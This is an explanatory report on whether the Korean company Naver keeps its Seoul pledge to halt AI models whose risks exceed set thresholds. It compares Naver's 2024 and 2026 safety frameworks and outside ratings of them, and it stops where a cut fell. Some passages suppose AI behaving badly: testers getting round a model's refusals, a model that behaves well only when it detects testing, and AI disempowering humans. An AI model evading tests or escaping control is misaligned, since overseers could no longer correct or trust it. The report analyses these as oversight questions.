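# Whether Naver keeps its Seoul pledge not to build or deploy AI models that are too risky

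## What did Naver promise in Seoul, and why does it speak of sovereign AI?

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's biggest web portal and builds its own large language models, the HyperCLOVA X family. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, it joined fifteen other companies in making a set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). One unusually strict promise is not to build or release a model if the company cannot bring its risks below limits the company has set in advance.

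A company can write such a rule into its policy and then ignore it, or follow the rule without writing it down. Whether the policy contains the rule and whether the company follows it therefore require separate evidence.

Naver designed its HyperCLOVA X models with a focus on Korean. Naver Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) gives the training mix as one third Korean text, one third text in other languages (mostly English) and one third computer code. A more recent model in the family, which Naver describes in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), has open weights, so outsiders can download it and run it on their own machines.

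### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the summit, six months after the first one at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and a second Korean company, Samsung Electronics. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025).

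The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the British announcement but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Each company was to publish a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Naver published its framework in June 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Naver among twelve companies with a published policy, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. Naver therefore did better than some signatories on publication, but the count doesn't measure how strong each policy is.

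The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. A smaller developer could try to argue that its models fall outside this definition. That argument would be awkward for Naver, because its August 2024 blog post, *NAVER's approach to AI safety*, called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model". The post is poor evidence of how capable the model was, but it shows how Naver classed its own product three months after signing.

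The strict promise is in the fourth of the commitments' eight paragraphs, and it depends on the first three. Under Commitment I, companies assess risk before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment II, they set thresholds, which are levels of severe risk they will treat as intolerable unless they can reduce them. Under Commitment III, they explain how they will reduce risk, including how they will secure unreleased models. The risk that remains after these safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

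Commitment IV then deals with a model that reaches a threshold. It contains three duties:

- (a) The company must "set out explicit processes" that it intends to follow in that case.
- (b) It may continue to develop and deploy the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".
- (c) In the extreme, if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

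A company meets duty (a) by publishing a procedure. Duty (c) concerns conduct, so a company could break it even with an excellent procedure on its website. Duty (b) concerns both, since it calls for written processes under which work continues only below the threshold. These duties leave much to the company's judgement. Under the wording "they assess", the developer judges its own residual risk, and the text does not specify how long a company may keep looking for a safeguard before it has to give up.

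An invented case shows why the word "develop" matters. A company has set its risk threshold at a model that could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. Two months into a four-month training run, its staff test a saved copy and find that the model can do this. They train the copy to refuse, but their testers get around the refusals in an afternoon. They take the chemistry papers out of the remaining training data, but the model has already learned what was in them. The security team then reports that it could not stop a determined government from stealing the model.

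Nobody in this story has proposed releasing the model, so a rule that covers only deployment would not yet forbid anything, and training could continue for two more months and produce something more capable. Duty (b) requires the company to pause training while it looks for a safeguard that works, and duty (c) requires it to abandon the model if it finds none. A framework that promises only to withhold risky products therefore covers only half of the Seoul pledge.

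The commitments allow a company to change its approach later if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. This condition matters for Naver because it replaced its 2024 framework in July 2026.

### Lee Hae-jin's argument for many AIs

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the summit on the day of the announcement, in a leaders' session that the South Korean president and the British prime minister hosted. He focused on the need for AI models that understand each region's culture and surroundings, rather than on thresholds, as The Korea Times reported in *Naver founder calls for different AI models to reflect cultural diversity* (2024).

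Naver explained its reasoning in a release of 22 May 2024. A search engine returns many results for the user to choose from, whereas an AI model usually gives one answer. Lee thought this would affect children and teenagers most. Lee also argued that if a few models dominate, people's picture of their own history will be limited to what those models answer, and cited the line from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about controlling the past in order to control the future. The proposed remedy was to have many models with different points of view. Naver said it would help other countries build theirs and would publish a safety framework the following month. The release does not mention the commitments Naver had just signed.

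This idea is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI built in and for a particular country, with its language, culture and institutions in mind. The Asia Business Daily, in *'Sovereign AI' Emerging as a Core Driver of AI Technological Innovation*, adds that it relies on a country's own data and infrastructure, and traces the idea's rise to worries about dependence on the values of American technology companies.

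Naver presented the framework in the same terms when it appeared, promising a "Secure Sovereign AI Ecosystem" in the headline of its press release of 17 June 2024. Chief executive Choi Soo-yeon claimed in the release that HyperCLOVA X had proven that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect an AI's safety as well as its performance. Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) closes with a plan to develop "safe sovereign AI" jointly with other countries. Naver expected the partners to identify what each culture would use AI for and the risks of those uses, improve benchmarks (standard tests) for risks specific to each culture, and build and distribute tools to go with them. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) omits the plan and keeps only general language about diversity and Korea's "sociotechnical context".

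Sovereign AI is also part of Naver's business. *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024) reports that Ha Jung-woo, then the head of Naver's AI development, told MLex in August 2024 that the company was pushing the concept as a business model. In May 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that Naver's cloud arm would help a Thai company, Siam AI, build a Thai language model. This doesn't make the argument insincere, and Lee was still making it in March 2025, when he told reporters that a world with only one or two AIs was "very sad", according to The Asia Business Daily. But a company that sells national models has an interest in a definition of safety that those models satisfy, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

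### What the Korean datasets measure

Most of that evidence comes from three Korean datasets that Naver researchers helped build. According to the 2024 framework, Naver applies these datasets to HyperCLOVA X.

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) deals with awkward questions from people who mean no harm. An earlier Naver model wrote three kinds of questions from Korean news headlines: questions on divisive issues, questions where a clear ethical norm applies, and requests to predict the future ("Should you invest in Samsung?"). The dataset has 49,000 sensitive questions, with 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones. An acceptable answer is harmless without being evasive, so a flat refusal doesn't count. The team then trained a filter on the data and used it to pick the best of eight candidate answers. Human judges found that the share of unacceptable answers fell from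 45.1% to 20.8% for Naver's model and from 22.4% to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

KoSBi covers prejudice against 72 groups in Korean society, including some that foreign datasets tend to leave out, such as people from particular provinces. It has 34,000 pairs of sentences, each a context and its continuation, labelled as safe or unsafe. The context matters because a harmless sentence such as "Yes, that is true" becomes harmful when it follows a slur. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *KoSBi*, tested classifiers that other teams had trained on older Korean hate-speech data. These scored between 38 and 53 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 71 for the best classifier trained on KoSBi. The older data contained mostly open abuse, and the classifiers missed bias that a sentence only implies.

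KoBBQ is a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The model reads a short scene with two people from different groups and must name the one who fits the stereotype. In half the scenes, the text does not give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for those scenes is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it, so a model that leans neither way scores 0 and one that always stereotypes scores 1. *KoBBQ* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapted an American test, BBQ, and found that much of it did not apply in Korea. For example, BBQ links drug use with poverty, while Koreans associate it with wealth. The team dropped some scenes, changed the target groups in others, added four categories (region of origin, family structure, political orientation and educational background) and asked 100 South Koreans about each stereotype to check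 that it existed.

### Where the argument holds and where it stops

Naver has a good case for local tests. Jin and colleagues also ran a machine translation of the American test, and in scenes without enough information the models usually looked less biased on it than on KoBBQ, the hand-adapted Korean version. For scenes that appear in both, GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.12 on the translation and 0.18 on KoBBQ, so a developer who relied on translation would have missed about a third of the bias. The new Korean scenes, which no translation could have supplied, drew the most biased answers when information was missing.

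The case for local *models* is weaker, at least on safety. In those same scenes GPT-4, an American model, chose correctly 96.5% of the time with a bias score of 0.03, while Naver's own chatbot, CLOVA X, scored 86.0% and 0.06. Naver's *Technical Report* contains a similar result. Its red team (staff who attack a model to find its faults) rated answers to hostile Korean prompts from 0 for harmful to 7 for safe. GPT-4 averaged 4.23, Naver's smaller model 4.21 and its larger one 3.82. The Korean model was clearly better on knowledge, scoring 84 against GPT-4's 66 on HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean language and culture. These are old models and the rankings may have changed since, but the results support only half of what Choi claimed, because local training improved performance while Naver's own numbers show no safety advantage.

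None of this addresses Lee's worry about history, which is about who writes the answers and would still apply even if GPT-4 were perfectly polite in Korean. His worry is reasonable, but it is different from the one behind Commitment IV, which is about severe risks.

The three datasets are close to useless for assessing those risks. A model could score perfectly on KoBBQ and still give accurate instructions for a nerve agent, since the test has no questions about chemistry. Multiple-choice questions about stereotypes also can't show whether an AI system would escape human control. Yet the 2024 framework mentions the datasets when explaining its safeguards against misuse, about a page after giving biochemical weapons as its example of a dangerous use, so a reader could easily mistake them for evidence about weapons. The safety chapter of the *Technical Report* covers toxic language, social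 bias and red-team attacks on topics such as illegal activities and professional advice, but it reports no test of whether HyperCLOVA X gives serious help with weapons or resists control.

Naver's command of Korean could also help it test for weapons risks, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Korean. Such a weapons test would differ from the 2024 plan's benchmarks for risks "specific to each cultural sphere", because weapons such as nerve agents work the same way everywhere.

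Lee's remedy also makes the Seoul pledge harder to keep across the industry. Each new national model that reaches the frontier adds a developer that must set risk thresholds and be willing to stop at them. The companies Naver helps may have made no such promise, and Siam AI is not among the twenty signatories.

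## Do Naver's written frameworks contain the promise?

The 2024 framework contains part of the promise. In it, Naver committed to hold certain dangerous systems back from release. It did not commit to stop building them, which is the other half of Commitment IV. ASF 2.0, from July 2026, has no explicit rule against building or releasing such systems.

### The timetable for loss of control

Naver's 2024 framework has separate tools for two risks, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The tool for this risk is the risk assessment scale, which is mostly a timetable.

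The scale sorts AI into three levels. "Frontier AI" covers the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver aims to assess these every three months, or sooner if a system's performance rises sixfold. "Future AI" means systems nobody has built yet, and Naver will decide later how often to assess them. For "hyperscale AI", the table gives the assessment cycle as "non-existent".

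So it matters which label Naver gives its own models. Its August 2024 blog post called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model, which would put it on the three-month cycle. But the closing pages of the framework describe Naver as the third company in the world to build a "hyperscale sovereign language model". "Hyperscale" may just mean "very large" there, but the framework doesn't assign HyperCLOVA X to a level. If Naver chose the hyperscale level, it wouldn't have to check the model for loss of control at all.

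"Sixfold performance" is also hard to measure, since a model that scores 84 out of 100 on a test can't score six times as much. Naver suggests using training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model) as a stand-in, because bigger systems usually perform better.

A worked example shows the scale of the jump. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. It has nothing to do with Naver's sixfold trigger. Take a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, and suppose that it trains on 10 trillion tokens (a figure chosen for the example):

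6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

A sixfold rise takes this to about 1.2 × 10^25. Naver could reach that by training the same model on 60 trillion tokens, or a 192-billion-parameter model on the original 10 trillion. Either successor would need an early assessment, while one with five times the original compute could wait for the next quarterly check. Better data or training methods can also greatly improve a model without extra compute. The proxy would miss that improvement, although the quarterly check might catch it.

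The scale is a reasonable timetable for assessing systems, but it doesn't specify what result would stop work. Naver doesn't name the tests its assessors would run or the findings that would count as alarming. If they found that the larger model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, nothing in the scale would require Naver to pause training or withhold the model, and the next scheduled check would be three months away.

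"Severe disempowerment of the human species" cannot serve as a threshold either, because it describes the catastrophe itself. A company needs a warning sign it can detect while it still has time to act.

In the Korean text, Naver (2024) states that loss-of-control risk does not rise steadily as performance improves, although some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. The English text omits this statement and describes Naver as checking whether the risk and the advance of AI are "positively correlated", which leaves the question open. If the Korean statement is right, the sixfold trigger has a weaker basis, because a dangerous change could come with a small improvement as easily as with a large one.

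### The matrix for misuse

Naver does have rules for handling misuse. Its risk assessment matrix classifies systems by whether their purpose is general or special and by how much they need safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterwards | Risk identified: "Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are taken" |
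| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open the system only to authorised users | High risk: "Do not deploy AI systems" |

The English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use. That makes the authorised-users cell very odd, because Naver seems to be supplying a weapons tool to approved customers. The example in Naver's Korean text is the development of biochemical substances, which a vaccine laboratory might do for good reasons. On that reading, the cell makes sense as a way to limit a powerful chemistry tool to qualified people. Naver also commits to keeping such special-use abilities out of its general products.

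The hypothetical model that could guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent is a general-purpose model with a high need for guardrails, so Naver would have to withhold it until the safeguards worked. That is a real restriction, and following it would require some sacrifice from Naver.

The cell for special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails is stricter still, because it has no "until" clause. Naver says such cases may exist "in theory", so the company probably didn't expect to use the rule often. The Korean wording is as unqualified as the English.

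Naver's press release of the same day describes a delay instead of a ban. It says Naver withholds systems that need extensive safety measures, "regardless of their intended use", until further measures have reduced the risk enough. Under the matrix, Naver would refuse a customer who wanted a high-risk toxicology system, but under the press release it could supply the system after adding safeguards. The release is probably just a loose summary, since both language versions of the framework contain the flat ban.

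The ban may be less firm than it looks, though. Naver decides whether a system's need for guardrails is high or low, and the framework leaves unclear whether new safeguards can change that rating. If they can, Naver could later release a banned system to authorised users, much as the press release implies.

### The 2024 text against Commitment IV

The misuse matrix gives an instruction for each cell, so it is the kind of explicit process that duty (a) requires. The written process for loss of control, however, ends at the assessment.

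Duty (b) ties both further development and deployment to the thresholds. Naver has written down only the deployment half, and only for misuse, where it says it will deploy a system "only when risks are sufficiently mitigated". But it doesn't say how to measure "sufficiently". A usable threshold might be that chemistry students with the model get no further towards making a nerve agent than students with a search engine. Under the current wording, two Naver teams could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the framework.

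Naver's framework only partly covers duty (c), the last-resort promise. The matrix's outright ban applies to deploying special-purpose systems, and a general-purpose system is put on hold for as long as its risks remain too high. Neither rule covers development, so in the hypothetical case Naver could finish training the model and still comply with its framework. The framework also doesn't address protecting an unreleased model from theft, the other danger in that case.

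The framework promises to manage risks at all stages "from development to deployment", but a company can manage a risk in many ways that don't involve stopping. A better defence of Naver is that it signed the Seoul text, so its promise not to develop such a model already exists in writing and the framework doesn't need to repeat it. That defence covers the promise itself but not duty (a), because Naver set out no process for halting development.

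### Who decides

The 2024 framework divides the decision among three bodies. The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group chooses which issues go to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that Naver created the center at the start of January 2024. The center had a team of about 100 led by Ha Jung-woo and answered directly to the chief executive.

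Final authority therefore lies above the team that wants to launch the product, which counts in Naver's favour. But the framework doesn't require the working group to report every bad result to the board, so the board may never hear of one. It also doesn't name anyone who can halt a training run while the board decides.

A year later, *네이버의 자율규제 현황 및 검토* (2025), a report by the committee Naver had set up to review its self-regulation, found a related gap. It recommended that Naver write down how it would investigate a failure in a commercial AI service, compensate the people harmed and prevent a repeat. According to the report, Naver responded that it planned to look at all the issues that came in through its monitoring system. The committee was considering ordinary products rather than weapons or loss of control, but it thought even ordinary products needed written procedures.

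### Why Naver moved from models to services

Naver (2026) gives three reasons for the new approach in ASF 2.0. First, Naver is building AI into its existing services, such as search and shopping, and the same model can carry different risks depending on where it is used. Second, those services now often combine several models, including some from other companies, so checking each model alone can miss problems that arise from the combination. Third, South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, took effect on 22 January 2026.

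Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, made the same case when he presented the text at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. He argued that the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to safely running services that tens of millions of people use, Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*.

These are good reasons to add checks on services, but not to drop the rules on models. A language model that invents a fact may do little damage in a shopping assistant and a lot in a medical one, and only a check on the service would pick up the difference. But a service review can't examine a model halfway through training, because it isn't part of a service yet. The same problem arises when a company publishes a model's weights, because other people then build the services.

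The 2024 framework also covered services more than this account suggests. Its Korean text defines "AI systems" as including models and services, and its matrix grades "AI service risk". Naver could have extended its checks on services and kept the deployment bans.

### The new risk taxonomy and impact matrix

ASF 2.0 classifies risks by who or what might be harmed (users, other members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and by whether the harm concerns life and physical safety, economic value or unjust discrimination, which makes nine categories. A chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent would fall under the life and physical safety of members of society. The categories therefore still cover severe misuse, although the new text never mentions biochemical weapons.

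Loss of control has no such place. Naver describes the taxonomy as a refinement of the *misuse* risks in the 2024 framework and doesn't mention that framework's loss-of-control half. The three-month cycle and the sixfold trigger are gone too. The closest Naver comes is near the end, where it discusses AI agents that act by themselves within limits set by users and promises to examine new risks as they appear. That promise could eventually lead to a loss-of-control rule, but it isn't yet one.

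A new impact matrix then determines how much care a service needs. The "special domain" now means the areas where the AI Basic Act recognises "High-Impact AI", and everything else is the general domain.

| Type of service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| **Special domain, high impact** | High | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
| **Special domain, low impact** | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
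| **General domain, broad use** | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| **General domain, narrow use** | Low | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems and improves the service after launch |

The highest-risk cell in the 2024 matrix ended in a ban. In this matrix, it ends in an assessment and continued evaluation, including evaluation after launch, which implies that the service goes ahead. None of the four cells contains an instruction to withhold anything.

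Under the new meaning of "special", a chatbot that many people use for many purposes would most naturally count as a general-domain service with broad use, even if its model could explain how to make a nerve agent. Naver would then have to prepare safety measures, but not to carry out the impact assessment required at the highest level. Under the 2024 matrix, Naver would have had to withhold the same chatbot until its safeguards worked.

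### What is left of the gate

The safety evaluation is the closest thing in ASF 2.0 to a test that a service must pass before launch. Naver checks whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, then uses the results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards". Naver says evaluations continue "even after launch", so the first one presumably happens before launch.

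ASF 2.0 gives neither the standards for the company-wide test nor the consequence of failing it. A generous reading is that a failing service doesn't launch, and this may well be what happens in practice, since it would be strange to hold such a test and ignore the result. But the written text would also allow Naver to delay a failing service, launch it with a warning or fix it after release. In 2024 Naver had at least committed to deploying a system only once its risks were sufficiently low.

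The new framework is stronger on organisation. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer, with staff dedicated to AI safety across the company. The teams that build models and run services follow the center's guidance, and the board makes the final decision. A review process called CHEC 2.0 covers each service from planning until after launch. Naver also commits to consulting independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions.

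This could make Naver's safety work better than it was in 2024, and a competent safety office may prevent more harm than a strict rule that nobody applies. The promise is still missing, however. The board can refuse a launch, but nothing in ASF 2.0 requires it to, however high the risk. Naver calls the AI Safety Center independent, but the center's stated tasks are management, training and support, and don't include a veto.

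### Is the 2024 framework still in force?

Naver hasn't said that ASF 2.0 replaces its 2024 framework. It now calls that framework "ASF Beta", a name that appears in neither the framework itself nor the press release that announced it. In ASF 2.0, Naver says it has "continuously refined" its framework since then, and Lee called ASF 2.0 an updated version.

In August 2026, Naver's website left it unclear whether ASF 2.0 had replaced the 2024 framework. The AI safety page presented ASF 2.0 and offered only that version for download, which suggests that Naver regarded it as current. But the 2024 framework was still on the site as a separate file. It is dated 17 June 2024 but lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, and the center didn't exist until March 2026, so somebody at Naver must have edited the file in 2026. The edit doesn't seem to have changed the rules, because the scale and the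 matrix match those in the web version that Naver posted in August 2024.

Naver still has its written bans on deploying some systems, and its loss-of-control check every three months, only if the Beta remains in force alongside ASF 2.0. ASF 2.0 seems to have replaced it, since a company doesn't usually keep a "Beta" in force alongside version 2.0, but Naver could easily clarify this.

The Seoul commitments require Naver to explain a change like this to the public. Naver has explained why it now looks at services, but it has given no reason for leaving out the deployment bans or loss of control, and it hasn't acknowledged that either is missing.

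## How have outside assessors judged Naver?

Outside assessors have given Naver credit for publishing a framework but low marks for its contents. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, both looked for a rule on halting development and didn't find one. The assessors all reviewed the 2024 framework, before Naver published ASF 2.0.

### Publishing a framework and keeping the pledge

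Outside assessors recognize that Naver has published a safety framework. METR lists it in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the companies' documents, but warns that a listing does not endorse the substance. SaferAI, in a study first published in December 2025, also counts Naver among the companies that published a framework as they had promised in Seoul. It mentions this only to explain which companies it chose to grade, and it then gave Naver 10%.

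The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, also judged the contents of the frameworks. In February 2025, when they were due, it launched its Seoul Tracker, a public report card on the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project (2025) reported that no company earned more than a B-, which went to Anthropic, and that six earned an F. Ten of the sixteen fell short on at least one component of the commitments. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies.

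The announcement doesn't give Naver's grade. In METR's index, six of the original sixteen signatories have no framework for severe risks. Four published nothing, IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Naver isn't one of the six, so if they received the Fs, Naver did not. An unofficial copy of the tracker also lists Naver as "Partial", and its totals (six fulfilled, four partial, six unfulfilled) match the published ones. The copy could be wrong or out of date, so Naver's verdict remains unconfirmed. "Partial" would reasonably describe Naver's framework, which restricts deployment but has no rule on development.

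Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project and made the tracker, introduced it on the forum LessWrong with the advice "Don't take the grades too seriously". Johnston described the tracker as one opinionated take on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Johnston found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

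### The missing rule on development

METR doesn't give grades. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, it checks twelve policies for nine common elements and records each one as present or absent. Naver has five of the nine:

- safeguards for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- a timetable for evaluations
- some form of accountability
- a plan for updating the policy

Naver's safety framework lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and any commitment to test a model hard enough to bring out its full abilities. It is also the only one of the twelve frameworks with nothing on protecting model weights from theft.

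Eight of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting development, though METR set a low bar for what counted. It included Nvidia's policy for a sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. A similar sentence would probably have been enough for Naver, so strict marking doesn't explain why Naver isn't on the list.

SaferAI gave Naver 10% on the same point, the score for a topic that a company barely acknowledges. Naver earned this score by promising to delay or withhold deployment. SaferAI's main complaint was that the framework doesn't specify any level of risk or failure of safeguards that would make Naver pause development.

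No company did well on this criterion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top mark of 50%. xAI's mark shows how much these grades depend on judgement, because SaferAI gave it for a heavily hedged statement that xAI might temporarily shut a system down. METR agrees with SaferAI about Naver, but it doesn't list xAI under halting development at all.

SaferAI gave Naver a better mark, 50%, for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a system. It thought the misuse matrix was clear, but wanted more detail on the basis for decisions and on who makes them. The second criticism seems inconsistent with the 90% SaferAI gave Naver for board oversight, which it based on Naver's statement that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. The two marks are compatible if the criticism is about who places a system in a particular cell of the matrix, since Naver doesn't say.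 But in that case 90% seems too high, because a working group chooses which issues the board sees.

### Where Naver's 10% comes from

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It sorted them into four areas and gave each area equal weight. Naver scored 7% for identifying risks, 7% for analysing and evaluating them, 8% for treating them and 18% for governance:

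(7 + 7 + 8 + 18) / 4 = 10

This put Naver eleventh of twelve. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Naver's marks on individual criteria vary much more than its total suggests:

| What SaferAI graded | Naver | Highest mark among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company evaluates its models | 90% | 100% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 90% |
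| A procedure for go/no-go decisions | 50% | 75% |
| Warning signs defined in words for each risk | 10% | 50% |
| A policy of halting development | 10% | 50% |
| Measures to keep models secure | 0% | 74% |

Naver scored 90% for evaluation frequency because of its timetable for loss-of-control assessments, and only Anthropic scored higher. But SaferAI gave it 0% for explaining how thoroughly it would test, for accounting for improvements made after training, and for letting outsiders vet or repeat the tests. Naver also scored 0% for sharing results, because it didn't commit to publishing them or to alerting the authorities to a dangerous finding. An outsider couldn't tell from the framework whether a quarterly check had taken place.

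The total is a poor measure of the Seoul pledge, because the policy of halting development counts for very little in it. That criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, the group makes up 65% of its area, and the area makes up a quarter of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325, or about 3%

If Naver had written a perfect rule for halting development and changed nothing else, its total would have risen from 10% to about 13%. Amazon scored 18%, even though METR found no conditions for halting development in its policy either. By the same calculation, Naver's evaluation timetable and board committee together account for about 3.4 of its 10 percentage points. Naver's score on the halting criterion is therefore much more useful than its total or ranking for judging whether it wrote down its promise.

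### Is the yardstick too strict?

One objection to SaferAI's method is that no company could score well on it. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational, and a young industry will compare poorly with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods. A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean Naver did a tenth of what anyone could reasonably expect.

SaferAI also calculated a more realistic maximum of 54%, which a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on each criterion from any of the twelve policies. Naver scored far below that and below the median, so the strictness of the standard explains only part of its low score. Strictness doesn't explain the missing development rule, because METR applied a much easier test and also found the rule missing.

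Naver's size is a better excuse for some of the gaps, since a company with less capable models faces less outside pressure to write detailed rules and may have fewer people to write them. But G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that is also outside the leading group of developers, came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so that comparison is not entirely fair to Naver. Magic, a small developer with a short policy, is a fairer comparison. It scored only 11% overall, but METR found a commitment in its policy to delay or pause development in the worst case.

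The exact ranking is less reliable. Naver's score is one point from Magic's and two from Cohere's, and the scoring depends on judgements about whether a passage addresses a topic "partially" or "moderately". SaferAI had two further researchers review the initial scores and published its reasoning for each score, which makes the judgements easier to check. Other assessors rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also looked at matters outside the written frameworks.

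SaferAI and METR both quote the English version of Naver's framework, which differs from the Korean text. The differences probably didn't affect the marks relevant to this pledge, since neither version has a rule for halting development.

### Can a document show how a company behaves?

SaferAI graded only the frameworks. Its first round of ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and reports on individual models. SaferAI dropped these because large companies publish more of them and because a test described in one report may never be repeated. As a result, a company with careful private procedures gets a low score if its public document lacks detail. If Naver had a strict internal rule for stopping a training run, SaferAI's method could not have detected it.

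A rating could also be too generous. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also checked only whether a process existed, not whether it was well designed, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to flag any dangerous model.

These problems are serious if the scores are read as a measure of safety. They matter much less for duty (a) of Commitment IV, which requires each company to set out explicit processes for a model that reaches its threshold. A private procedure may protect people, but it doesn't show outsiders what the company has committed to do. The document is therefore the right thing to grade for this duty, and Naver's low mark is deserved. The same mark is only weak evidence about duty (c), which concerns whether the company actually stops.

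In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Naver does not appear to be one of the nine. Even this wider scorecard relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also surveyed the companies, but four did not answer.

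South Korea's AI Safety Institute has run independent tests of AI models since it opened in November 2024, but kept the results private. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported that the institute decided in June 2026 to start publishing them gradually. The tests cover major Korean and foreign models, including open-source ones, so HyperCLOVA X would be a likely candidate. A published result could show whether a Naver model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, but not whether Naver would abandon a model that did, unless the institute also reported what the company did next.

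### No outside grade for ASF 2.0

No outside body appears to have graded ASF 2.0 yet, and the existing press coverage relays Naver's own account. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) reported in September that Naver was dividing the risks of its services into 110 types and checking 10,000 cases. Naver seems to be doing real work on ordinary products, but without knowing what the cases were or what counted as a failure, a reader can't tell whether any concerned severe risks.

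In October, *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026) contrasted companies' checks on themselves with the outside evaluations that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were bringing in. It described Naver and its Korean rival Kakao as moving in the same direction by widening the scope of their safety management. However, a company can widen that scope to cover every service it runs and still be the only judge of whether they pass.

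If SaferAI graded ASF 2.0 with its existing criteria, Naver would probably lose most of its 90% for evaluation frequency, because the framework no longer includes the three-month cycle. It could also lose its 10% for halting development, which was based on its promises to withhold deployment. It would gain marks for its dedicated AI Safety Center and for consulting outside experts. Its promise to publish regularly on its safety work, for example in an "AI Safety Progress Report", might earn some marks for transparency. These changes could roughly cancel out, leaving Naver's total near 10% even though its written bans on deployment are gone.

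## Has Naver's conduct tested the promise?

Naver's conduct probably hasn't tested the promise yet. Its public models have been well behind the frontier, and nothing Naver has published suggests that any of them came close to posing a severe risk. But Naver has disclosed so little about its testing that an outsider would struggle to tell if one had.

### How close Naver's models are to the frontier

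Naver has kept building models since it signed the Seoul commitments. In June 2025 it introduced HyperCLOVA X THINK, its first model designed mainly for step-by-step reasoning. On 29 December 2025 it unveiled two open-weight models. One is HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, which Naver also calls SEED Think 32B. The other is a smaller model that handles text, images and speech, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes it.

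The 32B model scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which compares AI models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied for first with 73. The best Korean model scored 45, so other Korean developers were about as far behind as Naver.

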